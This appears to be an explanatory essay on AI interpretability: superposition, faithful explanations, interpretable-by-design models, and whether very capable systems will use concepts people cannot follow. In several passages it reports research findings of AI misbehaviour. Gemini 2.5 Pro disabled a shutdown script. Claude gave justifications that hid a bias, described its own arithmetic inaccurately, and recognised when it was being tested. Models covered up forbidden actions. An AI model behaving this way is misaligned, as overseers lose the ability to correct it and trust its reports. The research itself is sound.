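# Building AI systems to be interpretable and communicative: the case for doing it now, and the case that it will not last

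## What it means to build a model that people can understand

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why an AI model produces its outputs. Early systems made this fairly easy. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, followed rules its programmers had written and could display the rule it had just applied. Modern language models contain no such rules. Their developers design a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers that nobody chose and nobody can interpret directly.

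Most research on interpretability tries to work out what goes on inside a finished model. A smaller body of work builds or trains models so that people can understand them. Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. Some treat interpretability as an engineering target like speed or accuracy, which developers can specify, train for and measure. Others expect very capable systems to use concepts and forms of reasoning that people cannot follow, in which case the methods that work today would fail on the systems that matter most.

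### From text to numbers and back

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, in which each layer has two components. The attention component moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and brings in a weighted mix of their information. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose individual units are the network's "neurons", then transforms each position separately.

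Neither component overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the total entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the total after attention has added its output. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the total at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

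A representation is the pattern of numbers a network uses to encode something between its input and its output. Researchers can sometimes work out what a representation encodes. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A representation of Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

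### Why the numbers are unreadable by default

A single neuron usually does not stand for a single concept (a distinction that a person or a model uses to sort cases), which makes models harder to understand. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

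The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "written in French") than it has dimensions. This is possible because most features occur rarely. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions as far fewer active features at any moment than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features in total.

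Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Suppose a layer has room for a single number $h$ but needs to record two features, "written in French" ($f_1$) and "mentions a dog" ($f_2$), each equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise. It can store

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

If a model uses one number to represent both French and dogs, 1 can mean French, −1 a dog, and 0 neither. A reader that takes positive values as French and negative values as dogs is right unless both features occur together, when they cancel and the reader misses both. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected number of errors is $2p^2$. Using the number only for French and always guessing that there is no dog gives $p$ expected errors. Sharing the number therefore produces fewer errors whenever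 $p$ is below one half. For features that occur in one text in a hundred, it produces one fiftieth as many.

The same trick packs three features into two dimensions by pointing their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, at strength $t$, a readout along its own direction gives $t$ and a readout along either of the others gives $-t/2$. Discarding negative values therefore recovers the feature exactly. But when all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish the result from an empty input.

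This gives the network more capacity but makes it harder for people to interpret. In the one-number example, the best linear readout explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. Linear readouts, known as probes, are a standard tool for checking whether a model encodes some property, so a researcher could get a poor score and wrongly conclude that the property is absent.

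Researchers do not yet know how much of the unreadability of large models comes from superposition. Small networks trained to test for superposition do show it, but polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Barez and colleagues accordingly class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They also argue that it is not inevitable, because it develops in training only when the architecture allows it, and a designer could choose an architecture that does not.

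### Inspecting a model, and getting help from one

People who want understandable AI often conflate two goals. One is to build a model that an expert can examine. The other is to build a communicative system that explains what it knows and how it works to a particular person, adapting to what that person understands. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, call the first kind of work "inspective" and the second "agentic". By their definition, an agentic method assists the user on its own initiative over several turns of conversation, using its estimate of what the user knows and finds confusing, and this in turn helps the user understand the model better.

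Being interpretable and being communicative are different properties, as adding 36 and 59 shows. Anyone who reads code can check every step of a ten-line program that does column addition. But the program prints only 95, so a child who has never heard of carrying learns nothing from it. Claude can explain carrying to the same child, notice the child's mistake and try another example. But Claude doesn't add that way itself. Anthropic's researchers found that it uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

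The answer is fine as a lesson in arithmetic but wrong as an account of Claude, and readers can't tell that from the wording.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the output, and it can sound plausible without being faithful. A common example is a lender's model that cites income but relies on postcode. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found a similar real case in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer and assess pairs of synthetic applications that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and the model rejected one version and approved the other. Both written justifications focused on the debt-to-income ratio, which was identical, and neither mentioned religion. The ratio was described as an insurmountable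 concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

Across 2,500 applications, the versions with a minority religion won approval 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model's reasoning included religion as a factor in only 12.4% of responses. The effect is small, and the debt ratio no doubt mattered in most decisions. The models in the study also openly cited many of the other factors that the researchers tested. But a regulator with only one of those two letters could not have seen the problem, because it becomes visible only when the matched pair is compared.

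### Readable parts that do the work

One response is to examine the model's internals instead of relying on its own account. Interpretability is built in when the parts people read are the ones the model computes with, so that changing them changes the output. A speedometer is easy to read but doesn't meet this standard, because pushing its needle does not make the car go faster. After-the-fact interpretability applies a separate analysis to a finished model that nobody designed to be read.

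After-the-fact work can pass the same test, as the swap of Texas for California did, but researchers have to show this for each new result. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches one concept. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the entries may play no causal part in the model. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose dictionary directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The work is also slow. Anthropic estimated that understanding one traced computation took a few hours of human effort, for prompts of only tens of words, and its method captured only a fraction of what the model was doing.

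Designs with built-in interpretability try to make the test pass by construction. Barez and colleagues sort them into five families:

- Feature-sparse training lets only a few internal units be active on any one input, which leaves less room for concepts to share them.
- Weight-sparse training sets most of the connections between units to zero, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did at OpenAI.
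- Attention-sparse training thins out the links through which one position in the text draws on another.
- A fourth family changes the basic unit of computation, so that people study learned transformations instead of static patterns of activity.
- Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a learned curve on each connection, which a person can plot and look at.

Concept bottleneck models, which must route each prediction through concepts that people have named, rest on the same principle.

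### What a formal definition captures

All of this leaves "understand" undefined. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a definition they call inference equivariance. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's own way of inferring answers, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input $x$,

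$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

A model that people can understand gives the same result whether you run it and translate its answer, or translate its input and work out the answer yourself. The paper's example uses pictures of zeros and ones. The model receives two features, which translate as "is a one" and "is red", and produces an output that translates as "is even". For a zero that is not red, the model computes $(0,0) \to 1$, which translates to "even". The user hears "not a one, not red" and also concludes "even".

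Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. The definition also explains what was wrong with the loan letters. Someone who believed that the debt ratio determined the decision would have predicted the same result for both applications and been wrong about one. Checking every input is infeasible, though, because even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, about $10^{30}$.

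The larger gap is that agreement on answers reveals little about how a model works inside. If the labels on two internal units are swapped, so that the one marked "zero" detects ones and the one marked "one" detects zeros, a suitably adjusted model still gets every parity right. A follow-up paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), calls the ability to predict a model's outputs "essential (but not enough)" and adds three conditions. The model should keep only the information its task needs, its variables should mean what the user means by them, and its rules should take a form in which the user can reason. The second condition disqualifies even a decision tree, the textbook example of a readable model, if it branches on individual pixels. Under the third, the same model can be interpretable to a researcher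 and opaque to a student who can only reason in weighted sums.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that tying the definition to human concepts also invites a "streetlight effect", in which researchers examine the structure that people find readable and overlook other structure that affects the model's behaviour just as much. This objection is minor if models hold few concepts that people find hard to read, but close to fatal if capable models come to rely mainly on such concepts. The definition also takes the user's inferences $h$ as given, whereas a communicative system is meant to change them.

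### Where a designer can act

A developer who wants an understandable model can change its training data, architecture or training objective. The training data determines what the model has to imitate. Anthropic suggests that Claude may describe its arithmetic incorrectly because it learned to explain addition from human explanations in the training text, but had no such text to copy for the method it actually uses. The architecture determines whether concepts must share units. The training objective can reward the model for matching its internal variables to a human reference. Concept bottleneck models learn their named concepts this way.

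The fourth place is the conversation with the user, where a developer can work without touching the model's internals. Success there depends on what the person understands afterwards, which is hard to measure because the person's replies are part of the method, so no two runs are alike. The method also needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is better suited to high-stakes checks for deception, and they propose combining the two approaches. Researchers would question a model while altering its internals and compare each answer with what the alteration did, much as surgeons talk with a patient during awake brain surgery.

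## The case for making understanding a design target now

No single author sets out the whole case for treating interpretability as an engineering target, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Current models are opaque because their developers trained them to perform well and never trained them to be readable. No law of nature makes a capable model opaque.
2. If nobody trained a model to be explainable, nothing guarantees that an explanation of it is faithful.
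3. People can measure how well they understand a model, so developers can optimise for it.
4. Today's models mostly cooperate with researchers and do much of their work in human language. Researchers can therefore develop methods now that would be harder to start on later.

Developers should make human understanding of AI systems a design target now, instead of building the most capable model they can and trying to explain it afterwards.

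The conclusion depends on all four premises. Developers could skip the redesign if explanations of finished models were reliable, and they could postpone it if starting later were just as easy.

### From rule lists to language models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made an early version of the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin objected to the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and presenting the imitation as an explanation. If the imitation matched the original on every input, it could replace the original. So a simpler imitation must be wrong somewhere. One that matches the original 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the user can't tell which.

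An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different factors. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the fitted model could rely on race even if COMPAS does not.

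Rudin's alternative is to train a readable model in the first place. The training procedure searches a family of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as lists of if–then rules, for the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of training cases the model gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for length. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the procedure adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

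An algorithm called CORELS solved this problem exactly, in under a minute, for arrest data from Broward County, Florida. Its model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new arrest for anyone else. Rudin reports that the model is about as accurate on those data as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one error.

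Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, but limits the claim mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns already represent something meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. A language model receives raw text and has to work out its own features, and nobody has a short list of rules for a task like writing a contract.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, applied a similar idea to neural networks. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports Olah's hope for "deliberate design", in which engineers use their understanding of why a model works to improve it, instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever scores well. In Olah's analogy, someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after watching an engineer calculate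 the loads, they would be alarmed by a bridge built without calculations. Olah expected attitudes in machine learning to change in the same way once partial understanding became normal.

Olah also suggested rewarding a model during training for how it reaches its answers, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work, though this risks producing a model that only looks transparent. The hope for deliberate design depended on it outperforming automated trial and error, which it has so far done only in some cases. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists architectures that researchers improved after studying what earlier networks had learned, but most developers still work by trial and error.

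Rudin and Olah were mostly concerned with what experts can see, while Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) start from the user in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*. They argue that a system can be a partner in thinking only if it understands the user, the user understands it, and both work from an accurate shared picture of the task. They propose engineering these properties explicitly rather than hoping they emerge from training for other purposes.

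One clear example is WatChat, a system that explains surprising results to programmers. Suppose a programmer uses JavaScript to sort 10, 9 and 1 and gets 1, 10, 9. A system of this kind would look for a mistaken belief that explains the programmer's surprise, here that JavaScript sorts numbers by size, and then explain that JavaScript compares them as text by default. WatChat represents each possible misconception as a small faulty program and uses Bayesian inference to find the most likely one.

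An explanation also has to address what a particular person has got wrong, which a readable mechanism alone does not do. But WatChat explains JavaScript, which follows published rules, and nobody has such rules for a language model. A system that modelled its user well but had no faithful account of itself could give convincing explanations that were wrong. Collins and colleagues themselves warn that designers can use models of people to mislead or manipulate them.

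In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and capability. He bet that within five to ten years researchers would have the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. But he also thought that AI might match the combined abilities of a nation of geniuses by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

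Amodei agrees that models are hard to read because nobody optimised them to be legible. But his essay proposes scanning finished models, so it supports acting quickly more than redesigning models. The scans were also far from complete. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work and now puts more of its effort into research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

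The most explicit proposal for this redesign is *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), a position paper by Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs. They want developers to build models from separable modules with sparse connections, limit how many features share a unit, and keep tamper-proof logs of internal states. Auditors and insurers could then check a model's internal mechanism as well as its behaviour. A regulator could, for example, trace a decision through the model to see whether it complied with anti-discrimination rules. Nobody has yet met this specification at the scale of a leading model. *Interpretability as Alignment* acknowledges that the necessary tools and trained staff do not exist at scale. It does not settle whether the constraints would reduce capability, saying both that they "trade off against raw capacity" and that they may not sacrifice capability.

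### How well the premises hold

Developers do not train language models to be readable, but that doesn't show they could have trained readable models that were equally capable. Rudin's rule list shows that a readable model can be equally capable on one prediction task. Whether the same is possible for language models remains an empirical question.

Ordinary training may also produce models that are easier to interpret than researchers thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning and that earlier tools had failed to find it. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to the Hindustan Times report *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi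 Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a preliminary figure of about 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, but warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The models are different, and the newer audit counts each neuron's positive and negative responses separately.

*Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Nanda also doubts that labelling neurons gives a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with others. If Cammarata is right, there is even less reason to think neural networks have to be opaque. But the case for redesigning them is also weaker, because researchers could understand ordinary models with better tools.

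A modest form of the claim about faithfulness holds up better. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to imitations of a whole model, and it does not rule out a correct account of one part. For example, researchers found that when Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents Texas before answering Austin. They checked this by replacing the representation of Texas with one of California. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question, so people can test explanations one at a time.

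Researchers need to test their explanations of models, because wrong explanations often look right. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that could also respond to awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) shows that fifteen methods for highlighting the parts of an image a model relied on all still produced plausible pictures after the model's last layer had been filled with random numbers. Adebayo blames the models more than the tools, because each tool relies on the model organising its knowledge in a certain way, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that it does. Adebayo runs Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, and so has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but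 the experiment is easy to repeat.

Measuring how well researchers understand a language model is harder than counting rules. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI suggests one test. Researchers write down when a feature should be active, replace its real values with values simulated from that description, and see whether the model still performs as well. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers make progress on weaker ones.

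Developers can optimise any measure they can compute, but this helps only if the measure rises when people understand more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activations and how few features they used to do so. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the team learned far more when it tried the autoencoders on actual tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

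One reason to make understanding a design target now is that current models reveal a lot. In a DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added a line to the prompt giving shutdown priority, it complied every time.

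But this may not last. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These findings make the work more urgent, but they don't show that starting later would be harder. AI tools helped Cammarata reexamine GPT-2 XL, and DeepMind's researchers already have AI agents carry out some investigations, so the same analysis may get easier every year. Amodei's argument avoids this problem because companies may deploy very powerful systems before the research is ready, even if it speeds up.

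### Do people need to understand what they can test?

People trust doctors and drivers without inspecting their brains, and people cannot fully explain their own choices either. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) gives the example of a driver who cannot say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it. Engineers have also relied on machines they did not understand. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that steam engines worked long before anyone knew the underlying mechanics.

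Potts replies that a neural network should be much easier to study than a brain, because it is a closed, deterministic system that people built. Researchers can record every number in it, change one and run it again. This makes understanding a model a more realistic goal than understanding a brain, but it would still be unnecessary if testing how the model behaves were enough.

Testing may well be more useful than interpretability in the short run. Potts, who works on interpretability, says that anyone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should first pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, this didn't require finding a circuit inside the model. Evidence from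 a model's internals can also be less reliable than evidence from its behaviour. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved for Ourselves* reports a small pilot on the model Gemma 2 2B in which a probe of the model's internals did no better than chance on unfamiliar data, while predictions based on its behaviour stayed accurate.

Testing fails when a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. This problem has already occurred in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, and the model turned out to have become better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers found and subtracted the internal pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Potts expects behavioural tests to fail more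 often as the stakes rise, and therefore recommends a long-term investment in interpretability.

### Can a short explanation fit a complex system?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that this work will succeed, at least if it aims to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller one. Shortening an explanation also means leaving out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

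Hendrycks and Hiscott add that attempts to trace how models work step by step have a poor record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used for one task, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. They would rather study patterns spread across many neurons, which researchers can detect, strengthen or suppress without tracing every step. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare this to the way meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule.

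The argument from size is not always right. COMPAS used more than 130 inputs to predict arrests, and three rules did about as well. But few factors help much in predicting arrests, whereas recognising a pedestrian or translating a poem involves many.

For harder tasks, Olah's answer is that the explanation can be long. As Hubinger describes it, Olah imagines a process that turns a network into readable code, perhaps as much code as the kernel of the Linux operating system. Nobody can hold all of that in mind, but a programmer can look up the part that matters, and the code still includes the unusual cases.

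It is hard to know which part matters. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer, which again requires understanding the whole model. Self-repair makes this harder. When researchers disable one component, others compensate, so an important component can appear in an experiment to do nothing. A long explanation therefore avoids the limits of human memory but doesn't provide certainty.

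Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise people who analyse finished models. Their argument also implies that a model designed from scratch to be readable will be less capable or cost much more to run, a prediction developers can test by building one.

### Partial or full understanding

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind draw a different lesson from the same disappointments. Their team used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely, but in an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called the most ambitious version of that goal probably dead. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a version of it that they can test on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. They cite the Sonnet 4.5 case in support. The researchers there understood the model very incompletely, and the method that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the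 field had worked on for years, did no better.

Gao replied the same month and compared the problem to debugging. A programmer who adds print statements to a faulty program learns a little from each run and can easily be misled, but with a debugger they may see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding would help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming or only confused.

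Gao also argues that people who don't know why a fix works cannot tell when it will stop working. This is a weakness of the pragmatic approach. Subtracting a pattern worked on Sonnet 4.5, but nobody can say in advance whether it will work on a model with a different internal representation of being tested. The pragmatists can reply that they will notice when a method stops working, because they keep testing their methods on new models, and that the ambitious approach has not yet fully explained any leading model. If useful systems arrive within a few years, as both sides think possible, partial methods are the most likely to be ready. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but argues that it is worth attempting because the benefits would be very large.

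The more important disagreement for the design case is whether techniques for building interpretable models can become efficient enough for leading models. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge some progress but see no sign that they will. Gao does not claim that sparse circuits can scale that far either. Gao plans to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small 2018 language model, and use what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. That knowledge will be useful later only if much more capable systems still work in ways that people can recognise from the small ones.

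## The case that very capable systems will stop thinking in human terms

Some researchers accept that people can interpret parts of today's models but think systems much more capable than people will rely on concepts and reasoning that people cannot follow. Chris Olah, who is otherwise optimistic about interpretability, has made a well-known version of this prediction.

### Olah's curve

Olah drew a graph of models' interpretability against their strength. As Evan Hubinger describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, interpretability starts high, dips, climbs to a peak around human-level performance and then falls.

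The simplest models are easy to read. In a linear regression that predicts house prices, the coefficient for floor area is the amount that each extra square metre adds to the predicted price. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because, in Olah's theory, they lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires and rely on confused substitutes. An image classifier too small to represent "dog" might respond to a mixture of fur, floppy outlines and grass. With more capacity, a network can represent the real concept, which people recognise more easily. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, more interpretable than AlexNet, from 2012. Olah expected this improvement to continue until about human level. Beyond that, the network's concepts would still be sharply defined, but people would not recognise them.

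The dip is called the valley of confused abstractions, and it may not exist in language models. The forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* quotes an exchange with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks the graph is wrong for language models. Tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but researchers later found that tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones. The post suggests that large language models might still be in the valley, which would fit the curve. But if nobody can say in advance where the valley ends, almost any finding about a language model would fit the curve somewhere.

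Olah replied in the comments that the graph came from a talk in about 2017 and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. The graph was based on informal observations of image models. A classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Larger digit classifiers are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah listed several other possible explanations. The later models may pack fewer features into shared units (less "superposition"), or they may have overfitted less, learning fewer quirks of particular training examples. The pattern may also be peculiar to vision. For language models, Olah suspects that superposition matters most.

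These observations cover only the dip and the climb in the curve. No model in them is far better than people at its task, so the fall at the end is a guess that needs its own arguments.

### Unfamiliar concepts, wordless reasoning and sheer length

A capable system could become hard to follow in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A very capable system might use unfamiliar concepts, sorting cases by distinctions that people have never drawn. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, compares this to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and tries to explain how they work. The physicist may be honest, but the audience has no concept of an electron. For people to understand such a system, either they have to learn its concepts or a designer has to restrict it to concepts they already have.

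The system might instead reason in a medium other than language, even if its concepts are ordinary. When Claude goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas", the intermediate step appears only in the model's internal numbers. Even written reasoning may not mean what it seems to. The computer scientist David Bau told Persuasion that a model could invent its own jargon, or use words that look like English to encode something else. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised a related worry in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*. According to Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less effective, partly because models are gaining abilities that do not depend on putting their reasoning into words. The remedy for this problem is to keep the important steps in readable text, or to get better at reading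 the internal numbers.

A solution might also be too long for anyone to take in, even if every step is clear. A formal proof, for example, can run to millions of lines. A computer can check such a proof, and many readers can divide it between them, but neither option helps people understand a sentence that depends on a concept no human has.

### Matching human performance without human concepts

A model could go from worse than people to better than people without using human concepts, because concepts can differ in many ways at once. Olah's curve rules this out by putting concepts on a single scale, from confused through human to alien, so a model that keeps improving has to pass through the human ones.

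A simple case shows why good predictions do not settle which concepts a model uses. Suppose one tailor records each customer's height $x$ and waist $y$, and another records

$$u = x + y, \qquad v = x - y$$

The second tailor can recover the original measurements, because $x = (u+v)/2$ and $y = (u-v)/2$. Both tailors can therefore predict clothing sizes equally well, and nobody could tell from the clothes which pair of numbers a tailor used. With $n$ measurements, the description can be rotated through $n(n-1)/2$ independent angles without losing information, which is 4,950 angles for 100 measurements. In this simplified case, a training procedure that scores only the predictions does not favor the measurements people would choose.

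The second tailor's numbers are easy to convert, though. An unfamiliar description causes little trouble if it has a short translation, so pessimists must also explain why they expect translations to become long or impossible.

One possible reason is that developers train models for results. If a strange distinction improves a model's predictions, training strengthens it, and a familiar distinction earns nothing extra for being familiar. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes three pressures that could then lead away from human concepts:

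- There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people's choices partly reflect their needs and their brains.
- Some concepts that people lack may simply be more useful, especially for hard scientific questions.
- The true structure of the world may be very different from the everyday picture of it, so a more accurate model would look stranger.

The need to save computation gives very capable systems a reason to keep using human concepts. Nobody uses quantum mechanics to aim a cannon, because the calculation would take far longer and give the same answer. But an advanced concept can also reduce the computation a problem requires, as new mathematics often does, and a more capable system can more easily spare the computation needed to develop one.

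The essay predicts that these pressures will act unevenly. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so concepts of visible things should stay human. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. Physics has replaced most of its basic ideas since ancient Greece, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. Specialised concepts may diverge too. Nobody had a use for the concept of a pawn until chess existed, and a system that works in fields people have not yet explored may invent many concepts of that kind. The essay reports no experiments, but its prediction is more precise than Olah's curve. The prediction offers limited reassurance, because a model could look entirely readable when it processes photographs of dogs and still be unreadable when it does the scientific work people most want from it.

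The opposing view is that the world determines many concepts. Trees form such an obvious cluster that almost any observer on Earth would notice them. Researchers call a strong version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. The concept of betrayal depends more on how people behave, but a system that has to deal with people would probably need it too.

### The diamond in the vault

The most careful argument about translation comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one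 whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and leave a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks the same either way. But the predictor's internal state must somehow reflect the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a "reporter" that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

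Developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state $z$ into human terms and gives the answer $T(z)$. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video $v$ and the actions $a$, and gives the answer $H(v, a)$. In every training case that people judge correctly,

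$$T(z) = H(v, a)$$

The two reporters give different answers only when the footage would fool a person. If the diamond is gone but the video still shows it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The two get the same training score if people label every training case correctly, but the human simulator scores higher if people mislabel even a few, because it reproduces their mistakes. It would also do very well on any interpretability test that measures only whether users can predict a system's answers, since its answers are the users' own conclusions.

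Developers could try to favour the direct translator by penalising complicated reporters. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator only needs to find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they fall inside the vault or inside a thief's bag. That is much simpler than imitating a person's reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, or as the fields physicists use to describe atoms, the translator needs more steps to get from that representation to the diamond. The human simulator does not become more complicated, because it depends only on how people think, so for a large enough predictor it becomes the simpler of the two.

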